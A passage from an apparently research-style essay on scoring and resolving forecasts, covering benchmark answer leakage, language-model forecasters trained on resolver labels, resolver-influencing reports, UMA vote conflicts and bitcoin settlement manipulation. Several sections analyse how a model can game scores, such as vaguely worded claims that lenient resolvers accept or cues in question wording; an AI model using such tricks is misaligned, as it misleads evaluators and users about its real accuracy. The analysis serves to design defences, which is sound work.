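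Skipping questions can be sensible, since a trader has no duty to bet on everything. The AI system in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* avoids underspecified contracts and stops trading three hours before an event resolves. Skipping becomes a problem when a reader mistakes the forecaster's average score on answered questions for their accuracy across the whole site.

Scoring the total gain instead of the average removes the reason to skip, as the last column of the table shows. But Sempere and Lawsen point out that with totals, anybody can gain by copying the crowd if a website compares each forecaster with the average score of the others. For example, if two people report 0.6 and 0.9, a copier who reports 0.75 beats their average score by 0.0225, the variance of the two reports, whether the answer is yes or no. Sempere and Lawsen write that one of them, then among the top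 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community median.

The website can remove the incentive to skip questions by scoring each forecaster relative to the crowd's average forecast. Copying the crowd and skipping the question then both earn zero. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and the crowd reports c, reporting q has an expected gain of (q − c)². This is never negative, so they have no reason to skip. Forecasters can still gain score from knowing how the resolver judges questions. If the crowd reports 0.5 and a forecaster's probability differs by 0.3 because they know the resolver is strict, their expected gain is 0.09.

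### Clues left by the question writer

Developers often test language models on questions whose answers are already known, while withholding recent news from the model. The choice of questions can then give away the answers. Somebody might ask in 2021 whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. If that question appears in a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test.

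A larger problem is that questions written after the event can give away their answers. Dai, Teehan and Ren had a language model turn news articles into questions that were supposed to be ones somebody could have asked before the article appeared. One asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, and a sensible forecaster would give it a tiny probability. But the answer is yes, since the question exists only because of the news report. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they call this a subjective judgement.

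The arithmetic resembles that of annulment. Suppose such an event has a 0.1% chance of happening, and the writer is 4,000 times as likely to produce the question if it happened. Given that the question exists, the probability of yes is

0.001 × 4,000 / (0.001 × 4,000 + 0.999) = 0.80.

A model that has learned how the questions were made reports 0.80 and has an expected Brier score of 0.84. A forecaster who ignores how they were made and reports 0.001 has an expected score of about 0.20, even though 0.001 accurately reflects how rarely people find bodies in trash cans.

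To measure these clues, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news articles. For yes-or-no questions, they balanced the data so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time.

| Questions | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy of the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no, written from news | 50% | over 80% |
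| Four choices, written from news | 25% | up to 80% |
| Four choices, method repeated with a newer writer model | 25% | 55% |
| Metaculus | 50% | 55% |
| Manifold | 50% | 59% |

The small model could not have had information about the later events, and it did little better than chance on questions that people wrote in advance, so its success on the news questions probably came from their wording. Using a newer model to write the questions and giving it better instructions reduced the problem, but accuracy was still more than twice what guessing would achieve.

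### Why opposite versions are an incomplete fix

Dai and colleagues, and Paleka in earlier work, tried to correct the bias by slightly altering questions to produce ones with the opposite answer. This stops a model from gaining by always saying yes. But nobody would have asked these questions in advance, so the test still rewards the wrong skill. Suppose the dataset pairs the Omira Street question with one about a different street. A forecaster who gives each event a 1% chance scores an average of 0.51 on the pair. A model that recognizes the format and reports 0.5 for both averages 0.75.

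The altered version can also introduce clues, for example if an invented detail fits the rest of the question less naturally than the real one. The small model was right over 80% of the time on a balanced set, so balancing the answers doesn't remove such clues.

These flaws don't necessarily change which of two models scores better, because both face the same questions. But Paleka and colleagues warn that models may exploit the clues to different extents, which could change their ranking.

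### Repairs since 2025

One fix is to ask for a short answer, such as a name, instead of yes or no. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 745,000 of these questions from 248,000 news articles. They told the model writing the questions not to reveal the answers, but more than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer word for word. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a text search removed the rest. After further filtering, 52,183 questions remained.

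Training a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, some of which leaked the answer, made it worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions without the leaks improved its forecasting, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more.

*FutureSim* (2026) uses the same approach with stricter selection. It started with more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles from the first quarter of 2026 and kept 330 questions.

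A text search can't catch every clue. One of Chandak and colleagues' sample questions asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The wording suggests that parliament will confirm somebody by that date, even though it doesn't name the winner. Checking the finished questions for any remaining clues with a small model like DeBERTa would take little compute.

Writing the questions before the events is the more reliable fix. Bosse and colleagues did this, so their writer agents could not know the answers. Even then, question writers keep some of their habits. The share of the agents' questions that resolved yes was close to the share on Metaculus. Someone who knew this and reported 0.29 every time would have had an average Brier penalty of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always reporting 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which researched evidence for every question, had a penalty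 of 0.179.

### Writing the claim as well as the probability

A forecaster has even more freedom if they write the claim that the resolver will judge. Chandak and colleagues' model writes a short answer to each question and states a probability r that it is correct. A second language model acts as the resolver by comparing the answer with the one in the news article. The score is 1 − (1 − r)² if the resolver accepts the answer and −r² if it doesn't. If the resolver accepts the answer with probability q, the expected score is

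q[1 − (1 − r)²] − (1 − q)r² = 2qr − r².

The best report is r = q, which gives an expected score of q². The forecaster therefore has an incentive to state the probability honestly, but also to choose the answer the resolver is most likely to accept. When the answer has to be a name, this is usually the most likely name. When the forecaster can write any claim, vague wording gives a higher expected score, as in these claims about the Harbour Street bridge.

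| Claim | Chance that the resolver accepts it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Private cars will cross by 1 June | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The bridge will reopen to traffic by 1 June | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| At least some vehicles or bicycles will cross by 1 June | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| There will be significant progress towards reopening by 1 June | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The last claim earns the most and tells a driver the least.

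Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained with this score alone answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero about 40% of the time. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of only 0.0025, so guessing gained the model little. Adding one point for each accepted answer raised that expected score to 0.0525 without changing the best probability to report, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The extra point also increases the reward for wording that a lenient resolver will accept.

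The resolver in this experiment was fairly accurate. Two different models agreed on about 97% of their judgements, and manual checks found them right at least 95% of the time. But these averages don't show how the resolver would handle answers that a forecaster had chosen because they might be wrongly accepted.

### Defences against self-worded claims

The simplest defence is to have someone other than the forecaster set the criteria. For the question about Ukraine's prime minister, the criteria require the full name as it appears in parliament's announcement, so "a senior official" would fail. If forecasters propose their own claims, another person can write the criteria before the forecaster states a probability, because a forecaster who has already committed to a number will argue for criteria that suit it.

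Resolution criteria written by someone other than the forecaster can still have flaws to exploit. Bosse and colleagues used separate AI agents to check each question's quality, whether it was ambiguous, and whether another agent could resolve it. Human experts then reviewed 149 questions and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. A forecaster who could choose their questions might concentrate on flawed ones like these.

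Having several people or models vote on each claim can backfire by making vague claims safer for the forecaster. If three independent readers would each accept a vague claim with probability 0.90, a majority would accept it with probability 0.97. Requiring all three to accept it lowers the probability to 0.73, but this works less well if the readers share the same habits, as Kota's language models did.

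Independent readers are more useful before the event. The website can show them several possible outcomes, such as an opening for buses only, and reject the claim if they disagree about which ones would count. This might have exposed the ambiguity in a Polymarket contract on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit by the end of June 2025. Wen and colleagues report that traders disagreed over whether his dark jacket, shirt and trousers qualified.

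A third defence is to also score the forecaster on a reworded version of the claim. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) measures a model's sensitivity to wording by how much its probability changes between two descriptions with the same meaning. A website could test its resolver the same way, by submitting both versions of a claim with the same evidence and counting how often the rulings differ.

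Negating a claim is easier than paraphrasing it exactly. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a language model judged 1,580 of 1,581 automatically generated negations to be valid. A manual check of 50 approved cases found no errors, which puts the error rate below about 6% with 95% confidence.

Suppose a lenient resolver would accept "there will be significant progress" with probability 0.90 and "there will be no significant progress" with probability 0.60. A forecaster who reports on the two claims separately will give 0.90 and 0.60. These add up to 1.50, which shows that the resolver will often accept both. If the website requires the two reports to add up to 1, the best report on the original claim is 0.65, halfway between 0.90 and 0.40 (1 minus 0.60). The average expected Brier score on the pair is 0.77, compared with 0.91 on the original claim alone.

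This defence fails if the resolver is lenient but consistent. If it accepts the claim of progress with probability 0.95 and the opposite claim with probability 0.05, the reports add up to 1 and the forecaster still scores well for saying almost nothing. The website can instead ask other forecasters for their probabilities and pay only for improvement over their average. If they also report 0.95, the forecaster who wrote the claim earns nothing.

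## Forecasters who can influence the ruling

The earlier sections assumed that forecasters could predict the resolver's decision but not change it. In practice, a resolver may read the forecasts before ruling, and traders may vote on contracts they hold. Someone with enough money may be able to move the price that a contract resolves on. Each of these gives a forecaster a second way to raise their score, by bringing the recorded outcome closer to their report.

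### A resolver who reads the forecasts

Suppose the city opens the Harbour Street bridge only to buses and bicycles, and the administrator can't decide whether that counts. Left alone, they would enter a 1 with probability 0.6. But they also look at the published forecast and give it a weight of 0.2, so the resolution probability is

q = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2r = 0.48 + 0.2r.

A forecaster who reports 0.6 makes q equal to 0.6, so the report is accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call this a fixed point, meaning a report that still matches the forecaster's belief after they have made it. But it doesn't have the best expected score. Substituting q into the expected Brier score gives

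1 − q + 2qr − r² = 0.52 + 0.76r − 0.6r².

The slope of the expected score is 0.76 − 1.2r, which is zero at r = 0.633. Reporting 0.633 makes the resolution probability 0.607, so the forecaster knowingly overstates it by 0.027. Their expected score rises from 0.7600 to 0.7607.

Exaggerating improves the expected Brier score because that score includes two losses, q(1 − q) for uncertainty and (r − q)² for inaccuracy. Forecasters normally can't affect the first, but here a higher report makes the ruling more predictable by moving q further from one half. Raising the report from 0.60 to 0.61 reduces the uncertainty loss by 0.0004 and increases the inaccuracy loss by only 0.00006.

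If the resolver gives the forecast a weight w, the best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

r − q = w(r − ½).

The exaggeration therefore always moves the report away from one half. If the administrator's own probability had been 0.4, the best report would have been 0.367. The table shows how the distortion grows with the weight when the administrator's own probability is 0.6.

| Weight on the forecast | Best report | Resulting resolution probability | Gain over reporting 0.6 |
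|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.0007 |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.0023 |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.0080 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.0400 |

The logarithmic score has a similar effect, with a best report of 0.631 at a weight of 0.2.

Influence can also hide resolver error. In the original bridge example, the forecaster believed 0.80 and the resolution probability was 0.73. If that resolver gave the forecast a weight of 0.2, the best report would be 0.807. This would look like an honest report about the bridge because the effects of resolver error and influence nearly cancel.

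### Scoring rules for influential forecasts

The usual theory of scoring rules assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites McCarthy's explicit statement of this assumption in 1956. Oesterheld and colleagues dropped the assumption and proved that, for every strictly proper rule, there are cases in which the only fixed point (a report that equals the event's probability once the report is made) is not the report with the highest expected score. If the forecaster's influence varies smoothly and isn't specially chosen, a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 almost never has the highest expected score.

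A different rule can shrink the gap for yes-or-no questions. Let G(r) be the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes r and has no influence. The best report for a forecaster with influence then satisfies

r − q = wG′(r)/G″(r).

For the Brier score, the ratio G′/G″ is r − ½. If G(r) is e^(Kr), the ratio is 1/K for every report, so K = 20 and w = 0.2 give a constant gap of 0.01. But the penalty for a small inaccuracy is proportional to G″, which is almost nine million times as large at 0.9 as at 0.1, so forecasters would have little reason to be careful about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with a small enough gap has this kind of imbalance. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a class of rules that removes the incentive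 to manipulate in a model that includes audits.

Hiding the forecasts from the resolver until after the ruling is simpler. If that is impossible, the website can show only their average. With 20 independent forecasters, each has a weight of 0.01, and the best report falls to 0.601. One person who controlled all 20 accounts would still report 0.633.

Some proposed systems would instead use the market price to decide the outcome. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) discuss a rule that makes an outcome final once its shares have traded above $0.99 for long enough. People who hold losing shares could trade them with each other near $1 until the wrong answer became final. Rahman and colleagues think such a rule could provide a provisional answer, as long as anyone can dispute it.

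### Arbiters who also trade

Every scored forecaster has some interest in the ruling. Under the Brier score, a report of 0.633 earns 0.27 more if the resolver enters a 1 than if the resolver enters a 0. Someone who holds contracts can have much more at stake, and on some platforms the same person can vote on the outcome. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, designed a market for this situation. It has four steps:

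1. People trade shares with an automated market maker and pay a fee on the most they could lose. With a 5% fee, someone who buys a share at 60 cents pays 3 cents, and someone who bets against it at that price pays 2 cents.
2. Trading stops. Each arbiter in a small group checks what happened and votes yes or no without seeing the other votes.
3. Each share pays the fraction of arbiters who voted yes. If four out of five did, it pays 80 cents.
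4. The platform pairs each arbiter with another at random and uses the trading fees to pay them according to how their votes compare.

Arbiters may trade too, because the platform can't tell who placed an order.

Traders in this market bet on the arbiters' votes. A share is worth the fraction of yes votes a trader expects, so even a badly worded question has a definite payoff. But the arbiters' mistakes also affect the price. If each arbiter has the bridge error rates, a trader who believes the probability is 0.80 values a share at $0.73, however many arbiters vote. If a majority of three independent arbiters decided instead, they would outvote many individual mistakes and the share would be worth $0.78.

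Freeman and colleagues chose the fraction to limit the power of a single arbiter. Under majority rule, an arbiter who breaks a tie decides whether every share pays $1 or nothing. When shares pay the fraction, one vote out of m changes each share's payout by only $1/m. The table shows how much an arbiter with 1,000 yes shares can expect to gain by voting yes instead of no.

| Number of arbiters | How the others vote | Gain if the majority decides | Gain if shares pay the fraction |
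|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Tied | $1,000 | $200 |
| 5 | Each equally likely to vote yes or no | $375 | $200 |
| 5 | Each 90% likely to vote no | $49 | $200 |
| 101 | Tied | $1,000 | $10 |
| 101 | Each equally likely to vote yes or no | $80 | $10 |
| 101 | Each 90% likely to vote no | Almost $0 | $10 |

Resolving a question by the fraction of votes instead of the majority prevents the largest gains from lying, but it makes lying more profitable on clear questions, where one dishonest vote would rarely change the majority. The platform therefore has to make dishonest votes costly.

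### Paying for honest votes

It does this with peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers compare with those of others. Let μ1 be the chance that another arbiter will vote yes, as estimated by an arbiter who has concluded that the answer is yes. Let μ0 be the same chance as estimated by one who has concluded no. With the bridge numbers, μ1 = 0.89 and μ0 = 0.30. Let c be their midpoint, 0.595, and let k set the size of the payments:

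- If both arbiters vote yes, each receives k(1 − c).
- If both vote no, each receives kc.
- If they disagree, neither receives anything.

An arbiter who has concluded no expects (1 − μ0)kc from an honest vote and μ0k(1 − c) from a false one. The difference is k(c − μ0), or kδ/2, where δ = μ1 − μ0. The calculation for an arbiter who has concluded yes gives the same difference. A false vote can raise the value of n shares by n/m, so honesty is the best response if

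k ≥ 2n/(mδ).

With 1,000 shares, five arbiters and δ = 0.59, k has to be at least $682. At that minimum, two arbiters who both vote no receive $406 each, and two who both vote yes receive $276 each.

An earlier version of this payment uses the market's closing price instead of the midpoint. If that price is 0.73, an arbiter who has concluded no loses 0.43k by voting falsely, but one who has concluded yes loses only 0.16k. The platform would have to raise k to $1,263 to deter the second arbiter.

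The trading fee pays for these rewards and also limits how many shares an arbiter can hold. With a 5% fee, nobody bets against an event once its shares cost less than 4.8 cents, because the fee would take everything they received. An arbiter can therefore buy at most 21 shares for each dollar they spend. If f is the fee, B the most any arbiter can spend and M the total amount traders could lose, the fees cover the rewards when

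fM ≥ 2B(1 + f)/(fδ).

On a perfectly clear question (δ = 1) with a 5% fee, no arbiter may account for more than 0.12% of the money at risk. With the bridge value of δ, the limit is 0.07%. These limits assume that an arbiter can keep returning to buy at the lowest possible price. If each person can trade only once, Freeman and colleagues calculate that an arbiter could supply 2% of the money on a clear question with a fee below 5%. The number of arbiters does not affect these limits, because adding more reduces each one's influence but also divides the reward money among more people.

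The guarantee holds only if the other arbiters are honest. If all five agreed to vote no on every question, each would earn $406 per question, compared with an average of $256 for honest voting in the bridge example. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that arbiters could earn more by coordinating. The guarantee also fails if arbiters can bet on another platform, since the spending limit covers only one market. Choosing the arbiters after trading closes would at least stop people from buying shares in a market they know they will judge.

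### Votes by UMA token holders

Polymarket's disputes have few of these protections. Holders of UMA's token vote in proportion to their holdings, and the contracts normally pay everything or nothing. According to The Wall Street Journal, token holders can vote on disputes in which they have a personal stake.

In May 2026 the Journal published an analysis of a year of Polymarket and blockchain data. It linked at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

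James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He attributed the complaints to a small number of traders who had lost money and wanted someone to blame. A Polymarket spokeswoman said that UMA spreads authority across a transparent framework instead of giving it to a single decision maker.

The Journal's figures show that conflicts of interest are common, but not how often they change a ruling. An interested voter may hold very few tokens, or may have bet on an answer because they already thought it was correct. A better test would compare the votes of people who bet yes, people who bet no and people who didn't bet. Since most voters are anonymous, more of them could have a stake than the Journal found.

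A voter known as Scout defended the practice. He sat on the committee of UMA.rocks, a group that votes on behalf of other token holders and accounted for 8% of votes in recent disputes. The group fired him in April 2026 over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denied. He told the Journal that he routinely bet on disputed contracts while voting on them, and that voters with no money at stake spent at most five minutes on research. This may be true, but voters with a stake also benefit from researching which side will win the vote, as well as which side is right.

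The risk is more serious when a few voters hold much of the voting power. Rahman and colleagues report that the top five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes, and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to pass a ruling. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) describes how one actor used 25% of the voting power in March 2025 to settle a $7 million contract in a questionable way. Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

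### When voters follow the majority

Even voters with no stake in the outcome may have a reason to vote against the evidence. UMA penalizes those who vote with the minority, which it says pushes voters towards the correct outcome. This works when the truth is obvious and everyone expects everyone else to vote for it. It can fail when one voter has surprising evidence, because that voter may expect to be outvoted and penalized for following it.

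Suppose everyone gave the bridge a 98% chance of reopening, but one voter then checks and concludes that it stayed shut. With the usual error rates, that voter should still expect any other voter to say yes with probability 0.76, and so should vote yes to avoid the penalty. Under the peer payments that Freeman and colleagues propose, the voter would earn 0.20k on average by voting no and 0.13k by voting yes, so voting honestly would pay more.

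A voter who wants to side with the majority can easily use the market price to predict how the majority will vote. In the earlier model, relying on the price corresponds to a large weight w on the published forecast. If w reaches 1, then q = r for every r, so every price is a fixed point and the price need not be related to the event.

*Price as Focal Point* describes a similar loop in elections, where donors and journalists may treat a candidate's price as a sign of whether the campaign is still viable. The paper describes the evidence for such effects as mixed and direct effects on ordinary voters as the exception. Token voters have a more direct reason to care about each other's choices, but they also debate the evidence on the messaging platform Discord, which gives them something besides the price to coordinate on.

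Traders price in the expected vote, so if they learn that a large token holder favours yes, the price of yes can rise without any news about the event. One trader told the Journal that he had bet $567 against a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah. Israel then agreed a truce with the Lebanese government, and holders of 87% of the UMA tokens voted that it covered Hezbollah. To forecast that result, he would have needed to understand both Hezbollah and the token holders.

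### Moving the price that a contract measures

A forecaster can change the recorded outcome by persuading the administrator to count buses, or change the event itself by paying the contractor to finish early. Better arbiters and noise-corrected scores don't help in the second case, because the problem remains even when the resolver is perfectly accurate.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports evidence of the second kind in Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts. A contract pays $1 on "up" if bitcoin's price at the end of the five minutes is at least as high as at the start. The price comes from a service that combines data from many exchanges. A trader who holds "up" can buy bitcoin just before the end to try to lift the price above its starting level.

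In a typical period, people traded about 105,000 of these contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Even in a market this large, a small push in the last few seconds can decide a close contract, because bitcoin's price typically changes by only 0.07% in five minutes.

Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance before and after the contract's launch in February 2026. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the period, was 50% higher. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the contract was still close to even as when it wasn't. In those close periods, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas real news about bitcoin would have had a more lasting effect.

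They then labelled the 10% of periods with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. In those periods, a side that Polymarket gave at most a 10% chance ten seconds before the end won 34% of the time when the late trading favoured it, compared with 1% in normal periods. Some of this difference would appear without manipulation, because a large late order can change the outcome whatever the trader's motive. The reversals and the concentration in close contracts are stronger evidence of intent.

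Forecasters who never push the price still have to allow for people who do. Suppose a forecaster would normally give "up" a 0.99 chance but thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will try to push the price down, and that such a push would succeed 34% of the time. "Up" then has a 0.66 chance if there is a push, so the best report is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.66 ≈ 0.97.

Dai and colleagues identified 821 likely manipulators among about 243,000 wallets. These wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and roughly broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated periods. But a wallet had to make at least $2,000 in those periods to count as a manipulator, so the group probably includes some traders who were just lucky, and selecting them this way would also produce profits in those periods and none in the others.

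### Longer periods and average prices

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract uses the same price source but showed much weaker signs of manipulation. Late order imbalances rose by about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price and no reversal. Over a longer period, the price has more time to move away from its starting level, so a late push is less likely to change the outcome. This may not fully explain the difference, because if bitcoin followed a simple random walk, close finishes would be only about 42% rarer after fifteen minutes than after five. The fifteen-minute figures also come from before the five-minute launch, when fewer traders may have known the technique.

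Polymarket's change to the settlement rule provides a more direct test. In August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported the study's first version, the platform began replacing single start and end prices with averages. From 14 August, the five-minute contract used 60-second averages, so pushing the price in just the last ten seconds had a sixth of its former effect.

| Period in 2026 | Settlement price | Rise in late order imbalance since before the launch | Upsets of 90% favourites after a large late push against them | Upsets of 90% favourites in normal periods |
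|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February to 8 April | Single price | 50% | 34% | 1.0% |
| 20 May to 6 August | Single price | 30% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 14 August to 31 October | 60-second average | 13% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

For the last row, Dai and colleagues identified the favourite 60 seconds before the end, when the averaging began. The remaining late trading no longer had a detectable effect on bitcoin's price. They also checked whether manipulators had adapted by spreading their orders over the full 60 seconds, but found no concentration of trading in the close contracts where this would have been profitable.

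## What language models learn from resolved questions

A language model can learn to allow for the resolver's mistakes without anyone mentioning the resolver, because its training rewards it for matching the recorded outcomes. A human forecaster has to think about those mistakes to make the same adjustment.

### The training loop

Suppose developers use the Harbour Street bridge question for training after 1 June, when the website has already recorded an answer. The process has five steps:

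1. The developers show the model the question and news articles from before a cutoff date, such as 1 April.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. It does this several times, and because it chooses its words partly at random, the attempts end with different reports.
3. The developers look up the outcome that the resolver entered on the basis of later news.
4. A proper scoring rule turns each report into a reward.
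5. A training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then adjusts the model to make above-average attempts more likely in future and below-average ones less likely.

The usual name for this method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, where "policy" means the model's way of choosing what to write.

The table shows four attempts scored with the logarithmic rule. Each figure is an attempt's reward minus the group's average, so a positive number makes that report more likely in future.

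| Report | Resolver enters 1 | Resolver enters 0 | Average, perfect resolver | Average, bridge resolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.21 | +0.59 | −0.051 | +0.005 |
| 0.70 | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.015 | +0.040 |
| 0.80 | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.040 | +0.028 |
| 0.90 | +0.19 | −0.79 | −0.004 | −0.073 |

A recorded 1 always favours the highest report and a recorded 0 the lowest, so one question cannot teach the model to report 0.80. The model learns from the average over many similar questions. If such bridges reopen 80% of the time and the resolver is perfect, training reinforces the report of 0.80 most strongly. With the usual error rates, it reinforces 0.70 most strongly, because that is the report closest to 0.73, the probability that the question resolves as 1.

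With enough questions and a flexible enough model, the reward is highest when the report for a prompt x equals

q(x) = e0(x) + [1 − e0(x) − e1(x)]p(x).

The shift formula still applies, but the error rates now depend on the prompt. If a question's wording suggests that the resolver will get it wrong, the model can learn to use that cue.

Ye and colleagues prove a version of this for AlphaBet, a model that searches for its own evidence. They divide its expected loss into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from misjudging the evidence it did find. Neither gap includes resolver error, so a model that closed both would still report 0.73 for the bridge. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), accordingly defines the target of an event forecast as "an affirmative resolution".

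The result changes if the algorithm also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, as standard GRPO does. In the table, the rewards are spread more than three times as widely for a recorded 0 as for a recorded 1, so the division reduces the influence of the zeros on training. If the model's reports are evenly spread over those four values and the groups are large, Ye and colleagues' formula puts the new target at 0.90 instead of 0.73. The division therefore distorts the target more than the resolver's mistakes do, and in the opposite direction. When Ye and colleagues tested both versions, dividing made the forecasts overconfident and worsened both the Brier and logarithmic scores, but hardly changed how often the answer the model rated most likely was right.

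### Random errors and systematic errors

If the resolver's mistakes don't depend on the content of the question, they pull every report towards the fixed point, which is one third at the bridge rates. They also slow learning. The gap in reopening rates between two kinds of bridge is 85% as large in the recorded outcomes as in the true ones, so the model needs about 1.7 times as many questions to learn that one kind reopens more often.

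Systematic errors teach the model something false about particular events. Suppose all bridges have a 0.80 chance of reopening on time, but one in five is in a rural area with no newspaper, where the resolver misses 40% of reopenings. Elsewhere it misses 2.5%, so the average false-negative rate is still 0.10. The model will learn to report 0.49 for rural bridges and 0.79 for the others. Correcting these reports with the average error rates gives 0.52 and 0.87, which widens the false difference from 0.30 to 0.35. More training data would only reinforce the false difference in the model's reports.

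The reports alone don't show whether the model believes that rural bridges open late or that the resolver overlooks them, because either belief earns the same reward.

Olmin and Lindsten showed that random errors have this effect on an ordinary classifier. For forecasting models, the effect is still only predicted by theory, because the projects described below did not vary the accuracy of their resolvers. The rural example is realistic, though, since Bosse and colleagues found that AI resolvers had particular trouble with events that received little press coverage.

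### Three forecasting models and their labels

| | Future-as-Label | OpenForecaster8B | AlphaBet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.5-Air |
| Training questions | 5,120 yes-or-no questions from news | 52,183 short-answer questions from news and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus | 1,028 Polymarket events, with 3,965 forecast dates |
| Source of the recorded outcome | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading later news | For news questions, the answer in the source article | Final market price |
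| Reward | Logarithmic score | Brier score, plus one point for a correct short answer | Brier score |
| Evidence on label error | No measured rate | A second model confirmed 95% of answers from the articles | No measured rate |

All three leave out the division by the standard deviation.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 293 Metaculus questions. Training reduced its average Brier penalty from 0.247, barely better than always answering 0.5, to 0.179. On 500 new questions written the same way as the training set, the penalty fell from 0.243 to 0.198. Qwen3-235B, a model seven times the size that did not receive this training, scored 0.211 on the Metaculus questions and 0.226 on the other 500.

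Turtel and colleagues argue that their resolver's errors only add noise, because the resolver never sees the model's reports. This separation stops the model from influencing the rulings, but the resolver can still overlook rural bridges every time. Discarding questions that the resolver is unsure about has the same effect as annulling them, and it biases the forecasts if, say, a reopening is harder to confirm than a closure.

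The Metaculus result suggests that the model learned mostly about the world. Metaculus has its own resolvers, so habits specific to Gemini wouldn't have helped there. The improvement is also too large to come mainly from resolver error. At the bridge rates, adjusting for the resolver improves a forecaster's expected Brier score by at most 0.01, while training improved this model's score by 0.068.

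Chandak and colleagues report that when Qwen3-32B read the source articles, it gave the recorded answer to 95% of the training questions. This shows that most answers follow from the articles, but the articles could still be wrong, and two language models may misread the same sentence. For the test set, the researchers asked a model with web search to answer 1,000 candidate questions and removed the 15% that it couldn't answer. Some of those questions may have been sound but hard to research. The researchers did not filter the training questions this way.

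If 5% of the recorded answers were wrong at random, a model should report 0.95 for a right answer to which it would otherwise assign a probability of 1. If the wrong answers were concentrated in one subject, the model would become underconfident about that subject.

On 302 test questions, OpenForecaster8B had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which has about fifteen times as many parameters. Training also improved its calibration on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which test factual knowledge and reasoning. The answers to these tests don't come from news articles, so the model seems to have learned something general about its own uncertainty.

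AlphaBet's questions come from a collection that Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built from resolved Polymarket events for *Forecast-Dojo*. A yes-or-no market counts as yes if its final price was at least 0.99 and as no if it was at most 0.01. The model is therefore learning to predict Polymarket's rulings, including those decided by token vote. A contract like the one on Strategy's bitcoin sale would count as no even though the company had sold. Formal disputes are rare on Polymarket overall but probably more common in this collection, because it keeps only actively traded markets, where disputes are concentrated.

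One of the collection's filters could introduce another bias. It removes events for which the market had, on average, given the eventual outcome a probability above about 95%. For example, when traders give a favourite a steady 97% chance, the filter removes the event if the favourite wins but can keep it if the favourite loses. Surprises are then too common in the training data. The test events from the same collection passed the same filter, so testing on them would not reveal the problem.

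AlphaBet's Brier penalty on those test events fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. Market prices for the same events scored 0.498. On FutureX, a separate set of questions, the penalty fell from 0.612 to 0.528, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on the filter.

Ye and colleagues also had the original and trained models forecast without any evidence, and the trained model was still better by 0.035. It must have learned something general about how such questions resolve, which could be how often surprising events happen, how confident to be, or how Polymarket tends to rule. The experiment can't separate these.

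### Scoring rules that train differently

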